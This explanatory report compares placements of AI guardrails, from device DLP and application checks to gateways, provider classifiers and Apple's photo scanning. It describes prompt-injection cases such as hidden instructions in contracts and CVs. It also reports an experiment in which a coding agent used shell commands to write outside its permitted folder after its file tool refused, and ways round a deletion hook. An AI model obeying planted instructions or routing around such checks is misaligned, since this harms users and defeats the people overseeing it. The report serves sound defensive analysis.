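# Where AI guardrails should sit: user device, application, gateway or model provider

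## What is an AI guardrail, and where can it sit?

An AI guardrail is a check that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block, change or report what it finds. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to answer written requests, called prompts. A guardrail may be a simple rule that masks anything that looks like a card number, or a second model, called a classifier, that scores each prompt for signs of a particular harm. SCC DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, a guide for a platform that hosts AI services, describes guardrails as a protective layer that leaves the underlying model unchanged. That layer can sit on the user's device, inside the application, at a gateway that relays an organisation's AI traffic, or on the servers of the model provider, the company that runs the model.

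*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) represents the model and the guardrail as separate functions. A model M takes a prompt x and produces an output y. The guardrail G then processes y, so the user receives G(y), and a policy function assigns 1 to output that may pass and 0 to output that may not. This formula covers only the output, but in practice guardrails also process the prompt before it reaches the model and, if the model can take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, the actions it proposes.

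Guardrails are distinct from the refusals that a model learns in training, though people often confuse the two. When a chatbot declines to explain bomb-making, the user usually cannot tell whether the cause is the model's training or a filter. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the two separately. Developers train refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of requests that it should decline, or by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Detection systems examine the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes developing safer models from monitoring them in use, and suggests combining a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs.

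The main difference for placement is that a guardrail runs on a particular machine, while a trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and is present wherever the model runs. Whoever controls the machine can add, adjust or switch off the guardrail without changing the model. Anyone who can retrain the model can weaken the refusal, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to do so.

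Guardrails are not necessarily more reliable than trained refusals. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that training makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out, because language models are probabilistic. The same is true of a guardrail that is a learned model. The paper therefore separates "neural" guardrails from "symbolic" ones, which apply explicit rules and can offer guarantees, but only for requirements those rules can express. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) notes that trained refusals add no overhead when the model runs, while external layers can add delay and engineering work.

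Written instructions to the model are a borderline case. Developers commonly put instructions such as "never discuss another customer's prices" ahead of the user's prompt. These sit outside the model's parameters, but they work only if the model follows them, so they belong with the model's refusals.

### One request, from keyboard to model and back

Suppose an employee opens an AI assistant in a web browser, attaches a customer contract and asks for a summary. Before the request is sent, the laptop holds the whole contract in readable form, along with the typed request and whatever else the employee has open. The employer's IT department usually decides what software runs on an office laptop, while employees decide for their personal phones. A check on the device might be a program that watches files and the clipboard, or a browser extension. It could warn the employee, black out the customer's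 name or stop the upload. But it can examine only what the employee sends, and the application may add a good deal more before the request reaches the model.

The browser then encrypts the request. Network operators along the way can normally tell where it is going, but they cannot read the contract.

A guardrail can sit on the application's server. The employer may have built the assistant itself or may rent it from a software company. According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, first searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material and adds it to the prompt, a step called grounding. It draws only on files that the employee already has permission to open. The model may therefore receive the contract, some earlier correspondence with the customer and the developer's standing instructions as one long text. The application's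 operator has access to all of it, and usually also to the employee's identity and the earlier conversation. A check here could leave out a file that the employee has no right to see, or search the contract for hidden instructions before it is added to the rest of the prompt.

Some organisations put a gateway between their applications and the models. In the version SCC DigitalHub describes, the gateway presents the same interface as the model service, so an application can call it as if it were the model. The gateway can mask account numbers, reject a request or keep a record of it. To inspect prompts, it has to decrypt them, so whoever runs it, typically the organisation's own security or engineering staff, can read the full prompt from every connected application. Unless the application passes on the employee's name and role, the gateway can't distinguish one employee's requests from another's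 in the same tool. Not every request passes through a gateway. In the steps Microsoft lists, Copilot sends the grounded prompt to the model without routing it through a gateway run by the customer.

The prompt is ordinarily readable again on the provider's servers, because the model has to process it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a detection system can draw on the conversation, the user's past interactions, the model's written reasoning and its activations (the intermediate numbers it produces while working). When a provider hosts the model, guardrails in the other three places normally can't access these activations. The provider can act on its classifiers' results, or on human review of what they flag, by withholding a reply, ending the session or, in severe cases, contacting the police.

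The summary returns along the same route, so each stop can check again. Some problems appear only in the summary, such as offensive language or a figure quoted from another file that grounding brought in. In Copilot, the application runs "responsible AI" checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews on the model's reply before passing it back, a stage Microsoft calls post-processing. Microsoft says that in the related product Copilot Chat, the software that coordinates these steps also logs the interaction for auditing.

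### Four jobs that people confuse

All of these checks are called guardrails, but they serve different purposes. In the Product Hunt post *On-device, gateway, or model?*, security entrepreneur Hommer asks where guardrails should sit and observes that a bank worried about leaks has a different problem from a software team worried about prompt injection. It helps to ask whom a guardrail protects and whom its designers distrust.

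Guardrails against misuse of the model treat the user as the suspect and mostly protect people outside the conversation, such as victims of fraud, cyberattacks or abusive images. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and says that it reports attempts to upload child sexual abuse material. Determined users will look for ways around such checks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spread it across several accounts, which makes it hard to detect by checking one prompt at a time.

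Our employee, though, wants nothing harmful from the model. The employer is more likely to worry that the contract will reach someone who should not have it. Here the guardrail protects the company and the customer named in the contract. This is usually the job of data loss prevention software, which companies used to stop leaks by email long before they had chatbots. The guardrail's designers distrust the employee to some degree, more often for carelessness than for malice. They also distrust the recipient, which may be the model provider. In that case, a filter on the provider's servers can check the contract only after it has left the company.

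In prompt injection, the person to distrust is whoever wrote the content the assistant reads, and the employee and the provider may both be honest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and assume a firm boundary between the two, which current language models do not enforce. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives an example very close to the contract one, in which a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a hidden instruction to ignore the request and list any confidential content in view. The Record reports another example, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Here the guardrail protects the user and the organisation whose files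 the assistant can reach.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, sorts adversaries by role: developer, deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), end user, and the person who fine-tunes a model or builds software around it. This is useful because a control that works against one kind of adversary may fail against another. But the survey lists prompt injection as an attack by the user, which does not fit a case where an outsider hides instructions in a contract and the user opens it in good faith.

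The remaining job is to keep content suitable for the person who reads it. Here the guardrail protects the user, chiefly from the model, which may produce something abusive or unfit for a child. What counts as suitable depends on the reader, so a filter tuned for a 13-year-old would be too strict for an adult employee reading a contract. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for adolescents, argues that most existing guardrails look only at the current prompt and response, which is too little when the risk depends on earlier dialogue or the user's characteristics. It also cites evidence that stricter moderation can lead to refusals of harmless requests.

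These jobs are easiest to confuse when something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, repeats the programmer Simon Willison's warning about systems that combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If a hidden instruction in the contract makes the assistant email the company's prices to a competitor, the incident will look like a data leak, though it began as an injection. A filter for confidential data might catch the email. An injection detector might catch the instruction, but it wouldn't stop an employee from pasting the same prices into the wrong website.

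### Four tests for a placement

We can compare placements using four tests. Privacy concerns who can read the user's material, such as a contract, to check it, and what they keep. Coverage is the share of relevant requests that pass through the guardrail, whether or not it judges them correctly. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for the person being checked to disable, alter or avoid the guardrail. Accountability depends on whether an identifiable party sets the rule, can show what the guardrail did and answers for its failures.

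Coverage and tamper resistance are old concerns in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate access, because a barrier around the machine does not stop someone already inside it. It proposed a "reference monitor" that uses a list of what each user may do to check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

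Anderson required the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The report applied these requirements to an existing machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check for most of its own work, even when it was acting for a user. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

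Coverage is the degree to which a guardrail is "always invoked", and tamper resistance is the degree to which it is "tamper-proof". In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the original criteria to AI agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. They conclude that rules written into the prompt meet none of the criteria, because the model may not follow the rules, text in a document can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. A check outside the model can do better, but only for actions that pass through it. In one experiment with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, the tool for writing files refused to write outside the permitted folder, but the agent could still do so with a shell command. It did so in all five runs with a real model, in four of them after the file tool had refused. These runs show that the agent can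 bypass the check, but five are too few to establish how often this happens in general.

Li and colleagues also found that when a second model acts as the monitor, its input includes text written by the agent it is judging. They did not try to write text that would fool the monitor, so their doubts about its tamper resistance are untested. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports similar limits in its own monitor. That monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and the part that meets the third criterion is a pattern matcher that an adversary can bypass.

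That third criterion, verifiability, is a problem for AI guardrails almost everywhere. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a classifier that anyone can download, has 12 billion parameters, and no one can analyse it completely in Anderson's sense. Moving it from a gateway to a laptop would not change that, so verifiability is little help in deciding where to put a guardrail. The analogy with the reference monitor is also limited because Anderson's monitor looks up a permission, whereas many guardrails have to judge what a text means, and a table of permissions can't settle whether a text is harmful. The concept also assumes that every user has been positively identified, which a guardrail needs too if it applies different rules to different people.

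Privacy and accountability need a separate justification, because the panel only had to enforce the Air Force's existing rules about who could see what, while an employee's request may cross machines belonging to three or four parties with different interests. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and the Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern about human reviewers who read flagged conversations. Accountability can conflict with privacy. A log like the one Microsoft keeps helps to establish what happened to the contract, but it also creates another record of a confidential exchange, and it does not settle who is responsible if the check was wrong.

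Control over the guardrail, and with it the power to change the rule or turn the check off, usually falls as follows.

| Placement | Where the check runs | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The user's laptop or phone, including the browser | The employer on a managed device; the user on a personal one |
| Application | The assistant's own software and servers | The software company or in-house team that operates the assistant |
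| Gateway | A relay between the organisation and the models | The organisation's security or engineering staff, sometimes through a vendor |
| Provider | The servers that run the model | The model provider, which may let customers adjust some settings |

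## What can a filter on the user's device do, and for whom does it work?

If the employee from the earlier example pastes the customer contract into a chatbot that the company has never approved, the text goes straight to an outside server, bypassing the company's own assistant and its AI gateway. The company can stop the contract only on the laptop, unless it decrypts all the web traffic that leaves its network. The employee also has the most reason to object to a check on the laptop, because the same software may be able to read private messages, bank statements and anything else on the screen.

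### How software on a laptop reads a prompt

Security companies call the user's device and the software on it the endpoint. Endpoint data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for confidential material when it could leave the device, such as when someone copies text, uploads a file or pastes into a web page. It recognises the material by its form (the digits of a payment card, for example), by keywords, or by a label the company has attached to the document. Microsoft sells a version as part of Purview, its range of data security products. Once a company has enrolled a Windows computer, Purview can warn or block an employee who tries to share sensitive information with an outside AI site through the browser.

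Text that the employee types is harder to catch because it never passes through the clipboard or a file. But the browser holds the whole message before encrypting it. In a Microsoft demonstration, a user types restricted content into the chatbot DeepSeek, and the Edge browser blocks it when the user presses submit.

Whether a filter on the device works depends on the browser, the site and how the machine is set up. In mid-2025, around the release of Edge 138, Microsoft's documentation listed four AI services for the browser check, which was still in preview: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Copilot. In *DLP Policy*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Bosanac89 (2026) describes spending several hours on a policy that was supposed to keep sensitive information out of ChatGPT and Gemini but did not trigger. Another member replied that the policy works only on managed devices and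 that Chrome and Firefox need an extra extension. A company can easily believe it is enforcing a rule that an employee could avoid by opening a different browser.

### Unapproved tools and local agents

Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* presents device checks as a supplement to the company's server rules. Those rules can stop Microsoft's own assistants from processing highly classified files, but they don't affect what an employee pastes into another company's chatbot.

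Employees seem to do this often. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, for instance by putting company information into public tools. The figure covers several kinds of breach and depends on what people were willing to admit. The university does not sell monitoring software, though KPMG advises companies on managing AI.

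A security company's figure is similar. *How to Stop Shadow AI Data Leaks at the Endpoint* (Bhartiya, 2026), an interview with the head of BlackFog, cites research in which almost 49% of surveyed employees had used unapproved AI tools at work. BlackFog sells software that blocks such tools. Counting how often employees paste data into AI tools would be better than asking them, but most companies that can do this sell monitoring software.

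AI programs that run on the laptop create a different blind spot. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files and runs commands on the developer's machine, although its model runs on a server. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began letting security teams retrieve transcripts of these local sessions. The transcripts don't show how the developer has configured the program or what other companies' models are doing on the same machine. Software on the laptop can find that out by examining the laptop's files and the programs running on it. The article relies heavily on Token Security, which sells tools for this purpose. In a survey the company commissioned, 82% of 418 IT and security professionals said they had discovered an AI agent in the past year that no one in security or IT had known about.

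### Hooks inside coding agents

Developers can also put a guardrail inside the coding agent. Claude Code has hooks, which are small programs or requests that it runs at set moments, such as before it executes a command.

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a hook against careless deletion. The agent decides to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", which erases a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Claude Code first checks whether this is a shell command that uses "rm", as the hook requires. Because it is, Claude Code passes the details to a script that searches for "rm -rf". The script finds it and returns "deny", so Claude Code cancels the command and shows the model the reason. When the script finds no match, it returns no decision, and the command goes on to the agent's ordinary permission check.

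An instruction hidden in a document can't change how the script behaves, but the script detects only what its author anticipated. An agent could delete the same folder with a few lines of Python. The agent that Li and colleagues tested similarly used the shell to get around a restricted file tool. Anthropic says the condition that selects commands for the script to check is best-effort, and recommends the permission system for firm prohibitions.

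When a guardrail breaks, it can fail open, letting the action through, or fail closed, blocking it. Claude Code hooks can do either, depending on the fault. If a hook depends on an outside tool that is not connected, the action goes ahead. If the tool replies but Claude Code cannot read the reply, it blocks the action. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, warns that experienced programmers may use the wrong exit code when they want a hook to block an action. Unix programs conventionally report failure with code 1, but a hook that exits with code 1 lets the action through, even though the check has run. Exiting with code 2 blocks it.

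A hook can also send data off the device. It can send the details of an action to a web address or ask a Claude model to judge them, so the check itself may send the employee's files to another server.

### A guard model small enough for a phone

A script can find a forbidden command, but checking whether a payment is the one the user asked for requires a model, which takes memory and time to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models for text have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. On an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, they take seconds to return a result.

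*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping on its screen. Earlier guards mostly send each screenshot to a large model in the cloud, including screens that show messages, payments or medical records. MobileGrail runs on the phone and examines each tap before the agent makes it.

In one example, the user asks the agent to transfer money to a number given in a WhatsApp chat. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6 and is about to press "Confirm" at step 9. By then the chat is no longer among the few recent screens that the small model can take in. The guard therefore keeps a running record of what the user has authorised, what the agent has done, and any instructions that came from the screen instead of the user. It may intervene from step 6, when the recipient stops matching the record, and it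 must intervene at step 9. The researchers tested the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. It judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, and in 7 without the part about authorisation.

The version that ran on a phone has 2 billion parameters, which the researchers compressed to about 4 bits each. It used 3.67 GiB of memory on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for expensive phones, and took a median of 4.7 seconds to check each action. It correctly identified and blocked 71.4% of violations and wrongly interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers called over the internet from the same phone, took 5.1 seconds, caught 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%. The version on the phone kept the screens private and was no slower, but it was much less accurate. Both options are slow, and checking every step of a nine-step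 transfer would add about 40 seconds.

A version with further training did better when it guarded a working agent on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and the agent completed 58 tasks, up from 48, because it could return to the user's request after a block. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because the benchmark counts an interrupted attack as a partial success.

### Who sets the rule and who learns of a match

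MobileGrail gives its verdict to the agent and sends no screens elsewhere. But a developer could reuse most of its code to build a filter that reads the same content on the same phone and sends flagged screens to an employer or the police, serving them rather than the user.

Apple's nudity warnings are close to a filter that works only for the user. When an adult turns on Sensitive Content Warning, the phone blurs pictures it classifies as containing nudity, and the user can choose to view them anyway. Apple says that the analysis takes place on the device and that the company does not receive the pictures. Communication Safety does the same for children, but parents control the setting. Apple originally planned to notify parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent such a picture, but dropped the notification before release after critics warned that it could endanger children with hostile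 or abusive parents. The classifier would have been the same with or without the notification, so the objection concerned only who would learn its result.

Mike Masnick proposed in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) that social networks should work more like email, with a shared technical standard that many companies can build on, so that users could choose among competing filters instead of accepting one platform's rules. Bluesky, a social network that grew out of similar ideas, has partly done this. Independent services label posts or accounts, for example as spam or as graphic, and each user decides which services to subscribe to and whether the app should hide a labelled post, show a warning or ignore the label. The labelling happens on servers, while the app applies the user's choices. Bluesky still applies its own moderation in its official app and removes some material for everyone.

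User-chosen filters work well for keeping content suitable for the reader. They do little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to share abusive images will not subscribe to a filter that blocks them.

An employer's data loss prevention (DLP) software mainly serves the employer. Employees may welcome a warning before they send a contract to the wrong place, but they didn't write the rules behind it and may not know what the software records. Such monitoring is easier to justify on a company-owned laptop than on a personal phone, where the same software could read messages from the employee's family.

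| Filter | Who sets the rule | Who can switch it off | Who learns of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's nudity warning for adults | Apple trains the classifier; the user decides whether to use it | The user | The user |
| Bluesky's optional labels | The labelling service, which the user chooses | The user | The user; the posts and labels are generally public |
| Endpoint DLP | The employer | The employer's administrators | The employee and, if the policy reports it, the employer |
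| Apple's 2021 photo scanning plan | Apple and child-safety organisations | The user, by giving up iCloud Photos | Apple after 30 matches, then a child-safety organisation |

### Apple's plan to scan photos

The last row describes client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device searches for material that someone else has defined. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos that US customers uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies do this on their servers, where they can read every photo. Apple proposed to match photos on the phone and learn nothing about those that did not match.

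Child-safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) were to supply the list as hashes, which are short codes computed from the images. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to give a resized or recompressed copy the same code as the original. Apple would encrypt the list with a secret kept on its servers, so that the phone's owner could not read it, and then include the encrypted list in the phone's operating system.

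When the user uploaded a photo, the phone would compute its hash, look up an entry in the encrypted list and use both to encrypt a "safety voucher", a small file uploaded with the photo. The phone would do this without determining whether the photo matched the list. Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if the photo matched.

Each voucher contained a low-resolution copy of the photo under a second layer of encryption. The phone would split the key to this layer into shares, and each matching voucher would give Apple one share. Apple set the threshold for recovering the key at 30 matches. The shares work like points on a curve that takes 30 points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. Below the threshold, Apple could not open any of the copies, and the phone would occasionally send dummy vouchers to hide the number of real matches. Above it, Apple's server would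 check the copies with a different hash, and then an employee would look at them. If the copies showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple reported 3 false matches in a test on 100 million photos. It cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. At the assumed rate, if false matches occur independently, a library of a million photos will contain one on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 10^33. Even with six million photos, the chance is only a few in a trillion. But false matches may not be independent, because an attacker who can make innocent-looking pictures that match the list could send a victim 30 of them. This is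 one reason Apple added the second hash and the human reviewer.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson and thirteen other security researchers, objected mainly to where the scan happens. A server can search only what people send to it, whereas a scanner on the phone could search everything stored there. Apple's restriction to iCloud uploads was a policy it could change in a software update. The software also cannot check what a hash stands for, so a government with influence over the list of hashes could add a protest leaflet, and the phone's owner would be unable to tell. The paper compared the result to bulk interception, because the software searches everyone's photos without prior suspicion. It also doubted that scanning would catch determined offenders, who could alter their images or use another service.

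Apple had already answered several of these points in August 2021, when other critics raised them. Apple said it would use only hashes supplied by organisations under at least two different governments. Every phone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that auditors could check that it was the same. It also promised to refuse any government that asked it to search for something else. The technical measures would have made it hard for one government to add an image in secret. They offered much less protection against a government that passed a law ordering Apple to widen the search, because users would then have had to rely on Apple's promise to refuse.

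Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained its decision much as its critics had argued, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. When it dropped the plan, Apple also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which means that only the user's own devices can read the pictures. If a user turns it on, Apple can't compare photos with a list of known abuse images on its servers, and without the plan it doesn't compare them on the device either.

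### The EU's law on scanning messages

The European Union has been arguing about the same technique since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", against child sexual abuse. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages. The company that carries these messages cannot read them, so it would have to scan them on the sender's or recipient's phone.

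The EU's current rules on voluntary scanning for online child sexual abuse are temporary. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the previous rules expired on 3 April 2026, which left messaging companies without a specific legal basis for voluntary scanning. The new rules run until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026) records that members voted 314 to 276 to reject the new rules, but this fell short of the majority required. Parliament then excluded messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning reads a message before the app encrypts it. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes mass scanning, says the amendments also protect encrypted messages against client-side scanning. The member states approved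 the amendments on 23 July.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) reported on 1 December that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of it. A document leaked the same day made this less certain. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the section on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December they still disagreed on important points. If they fail, the temporary rules continue to apply.

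EU institutions also disagree about whom to scan. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants searches only of particular users and only with a judge's permission, a limit the Council and the Commission do not accept. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), written by a campaigner against the law, publicises an open letter from nearly 600 security and privacy researchers who want the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. On the other side, the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation quoted by the anoni.net community, argues that technology for matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. The Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI.

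At least nine governments want companies to be able to look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them. This goes well beyond the scanning Apple proposed. A list of hashes cannot identify a new picture or a predatory conversation, so companies would have to use a classifier, which would make some errors. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would not carry over easily to such a system, because there may be only one conversation to find.

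### Who can disable the check?

On company laptops, administrators can control Claude Code through a managed settings file. According to The Hacker News, its rules override those set by the user or the project. Anthropic says that managed hooks keep running even if a developer switches off all hooks in their own settings, and that administrators can also block users' own hooks. Managed settings also give some protection from the agent, because they are normally stored where only an administrator can change them, while a hook saved in the project folder is among the files the agent works on.

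Managing the device does less to extend the filter's coverage. The employee can still use a personal phone to photograph the screen, or to retype a paragraph of the contract and ask a chatbot about it. Hooks set up on the user's computer also may not run in Claude Code cloud sessions, which do not read that computer's settings.

People are normally administrators of the devices they own, so they can uninstall a filter or use another app. Even on a tightly controlled phone, a determined person can learn a lot about how the software works. In August 2021 a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating system, and other researchers soon produced unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second hash, kept secret on its servers, would catch such false matches. Its protection against tampering therefore depended on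 a machine that users could not reach.

This weakness matters only when the filter is meant to constrain the owner. People who turn off their own nudity warnings give up a protection they chose, and nobody else has much reason to stop them. A scanner meant to catch the phone's owner has to withstand the owner's attempts to remove it, and so does an employer's filter on an employee's personal phone. In both cases, making the filter harder to remove takes away some of the owner's control over the device.

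Software with that much power can also do damage by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Falcon is not an AI guardrail, but companies deploy it much like many endpoint DLP products, as a privileged agent that runs on every machine and that the vendor updates. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the computer.

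The update contained detection rules that used 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

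CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. It now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them, and Microsoft has worked on ways for security products to run outside the kernel. A guardrail in a browser extension avoids most of this danger, since a fault there is unlikely to crash more than the browser. But it is easier to get around, because an employee who can install another browser may be able to use that instead.

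## What does the application know that other layers do not?

An employee can avoid a browser's filter by opening another browser, but checks on the application's server still apply to anyone using the application. The server also has the employee's identity, the earlier conversation and the files added to the prompt. Whether a request is acceptable often depends more on this context than on the request's wording.

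### The end-to-end argument

Decades ago, network engineers faced a similar question about which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the applications that use it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be completed only with the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of the connection. The network may offer a partial version that improves performance, but the application still has to do the job itself.

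The paper's main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from disk and sends it over the network in pieces, and the other half of the program, on B, writes it to disk. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy it badly, the network may lose a piece, or either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only one of these failures. The paper proposes storing a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, along with the file. After B writes its copy, it reads the copy back, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the checksums differ, the program tries again.

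Programmers at MIT assumed that their files were safe because their network checked each packet as it travelled between gateways (here, machines that joined one local network to the next). But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. The errors gradually corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

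Some error correction in the network is still worthwhile, though it doesn't have to be perfect. If the network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Saltzer and colleagues also warn against putting too much into a shared layer, because this adds overhead even for applications that don't need the function, and the shared layer may have too little information to do the job efficiently.

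### When the end of the line is the problem

The argument carries over well to guardrails that depend on context, since even a gateway relies on the application to identify the employee. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because a checksum shows with near certainty whether a file is intact, while no calculation proves that a reply is harmless. Nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent, either, whereas a program can resend a damaged file.

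Trust is a bigger difficulty. In the file transfer, both ends want the file to arrive intact. When someone misuses a model, the user at one end is the attacker, and the maker of the application may be careless or complicit. For example, the developer of an app for faking nude pictures knows what the app's users are doing and doesn't want to stop them, and the person in the picture is at neither end of the connection.

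Saltzer and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in discussing encryption. They wanted applications to encrypt their own messages, but accepted that the network might also encrypt all traffic to prevent a misbehaving user or program from deliberately exposing information. They considered this a separate requirement, and thought neither kind of encryption could fully meet both. Moors's *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* makes trust a criterion for deciding where a function belongs. David Clark, one of the three original authors, returned to the subject in 2000. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark recognised that the internet had filled with people, such as spammers, who might not care about others' interests.

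The original paper calls its argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and advises designers to identify the endpoints carefully. For guardrails, that means asking whom the check protects. The application is a good place for checks that protect its users and the organisation that runs it, but a poor place for checks that protect outsiders from either of them.

### Checks before and after the model call

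In the simplest arrangement, which SCC DigitalHub calls application-integrated guardrails, the developer's code runs one function before it sends the prompt and another when the reply arrives. The input function might remove personal data or reject a request unrelated to the application's purpose. The output function might compare the reply with the documents the application retrieved, or check that it has the format the rest of the software requires.

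Developers can use existing tools for much of this. Guardrails AI, an open-source framework, can prompt the model again if a reply fails a check, much as the file-transfer program retries. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers define which paths a conversation may take.

Both tools can also run at a gateway, but inside the application their checks can look up the user's job title or age and the earlier parts of the session that led to the question.

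### One prompt, two applications

Suppose a hospital pharmacist using a drug information tool and a 12-year-old using a maths tutor both ask how much paracetamol would damage someone's liver.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's AI tool about a toxic dose. She has logged in with a hospital account that records her profession, and the tool's rules let clinical staff ask about toxic doses, so the application sends her question to the model. An output check then compares the model's answer with the hospital's poisoning guideline and withholds the answer if the two disagree. If a receptionist asks the same question, the tool might refer him to the pharmacy.

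A tutoring application has a record that the account belongs to a child and that the lesson is about fractions. When the child asks an off-topic question that could be a sign of danger, the application doesn't send it to the model. It shows a message, written in advance by a specialist, that tells her where to find help. The application can also use the session history. She may just be curious if she has just solved a problem about doses of medicine, but if she wrote ten minutes earlier that she did not want to be alive, the application might also alert an adult.

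A filter that receives only the question has to treat the pharmacist and the child alike. Suppose pharmacists send nine in ten of these prompts and children send one in ten. Allowing them all is wrong 10% of the time, and blocking them all is wrong 90% of the time. A better classifier can't get below 10%, because the words are identical. In general, if a share p of identical prompts is proper, the error rate can't fall below the smaller of p and 1 − p without more information. The filter's designer may still prefer to block everything, since harm to one child is worse than inconvenience to nine pharmacists, but the hospital's tool would then be of little use.

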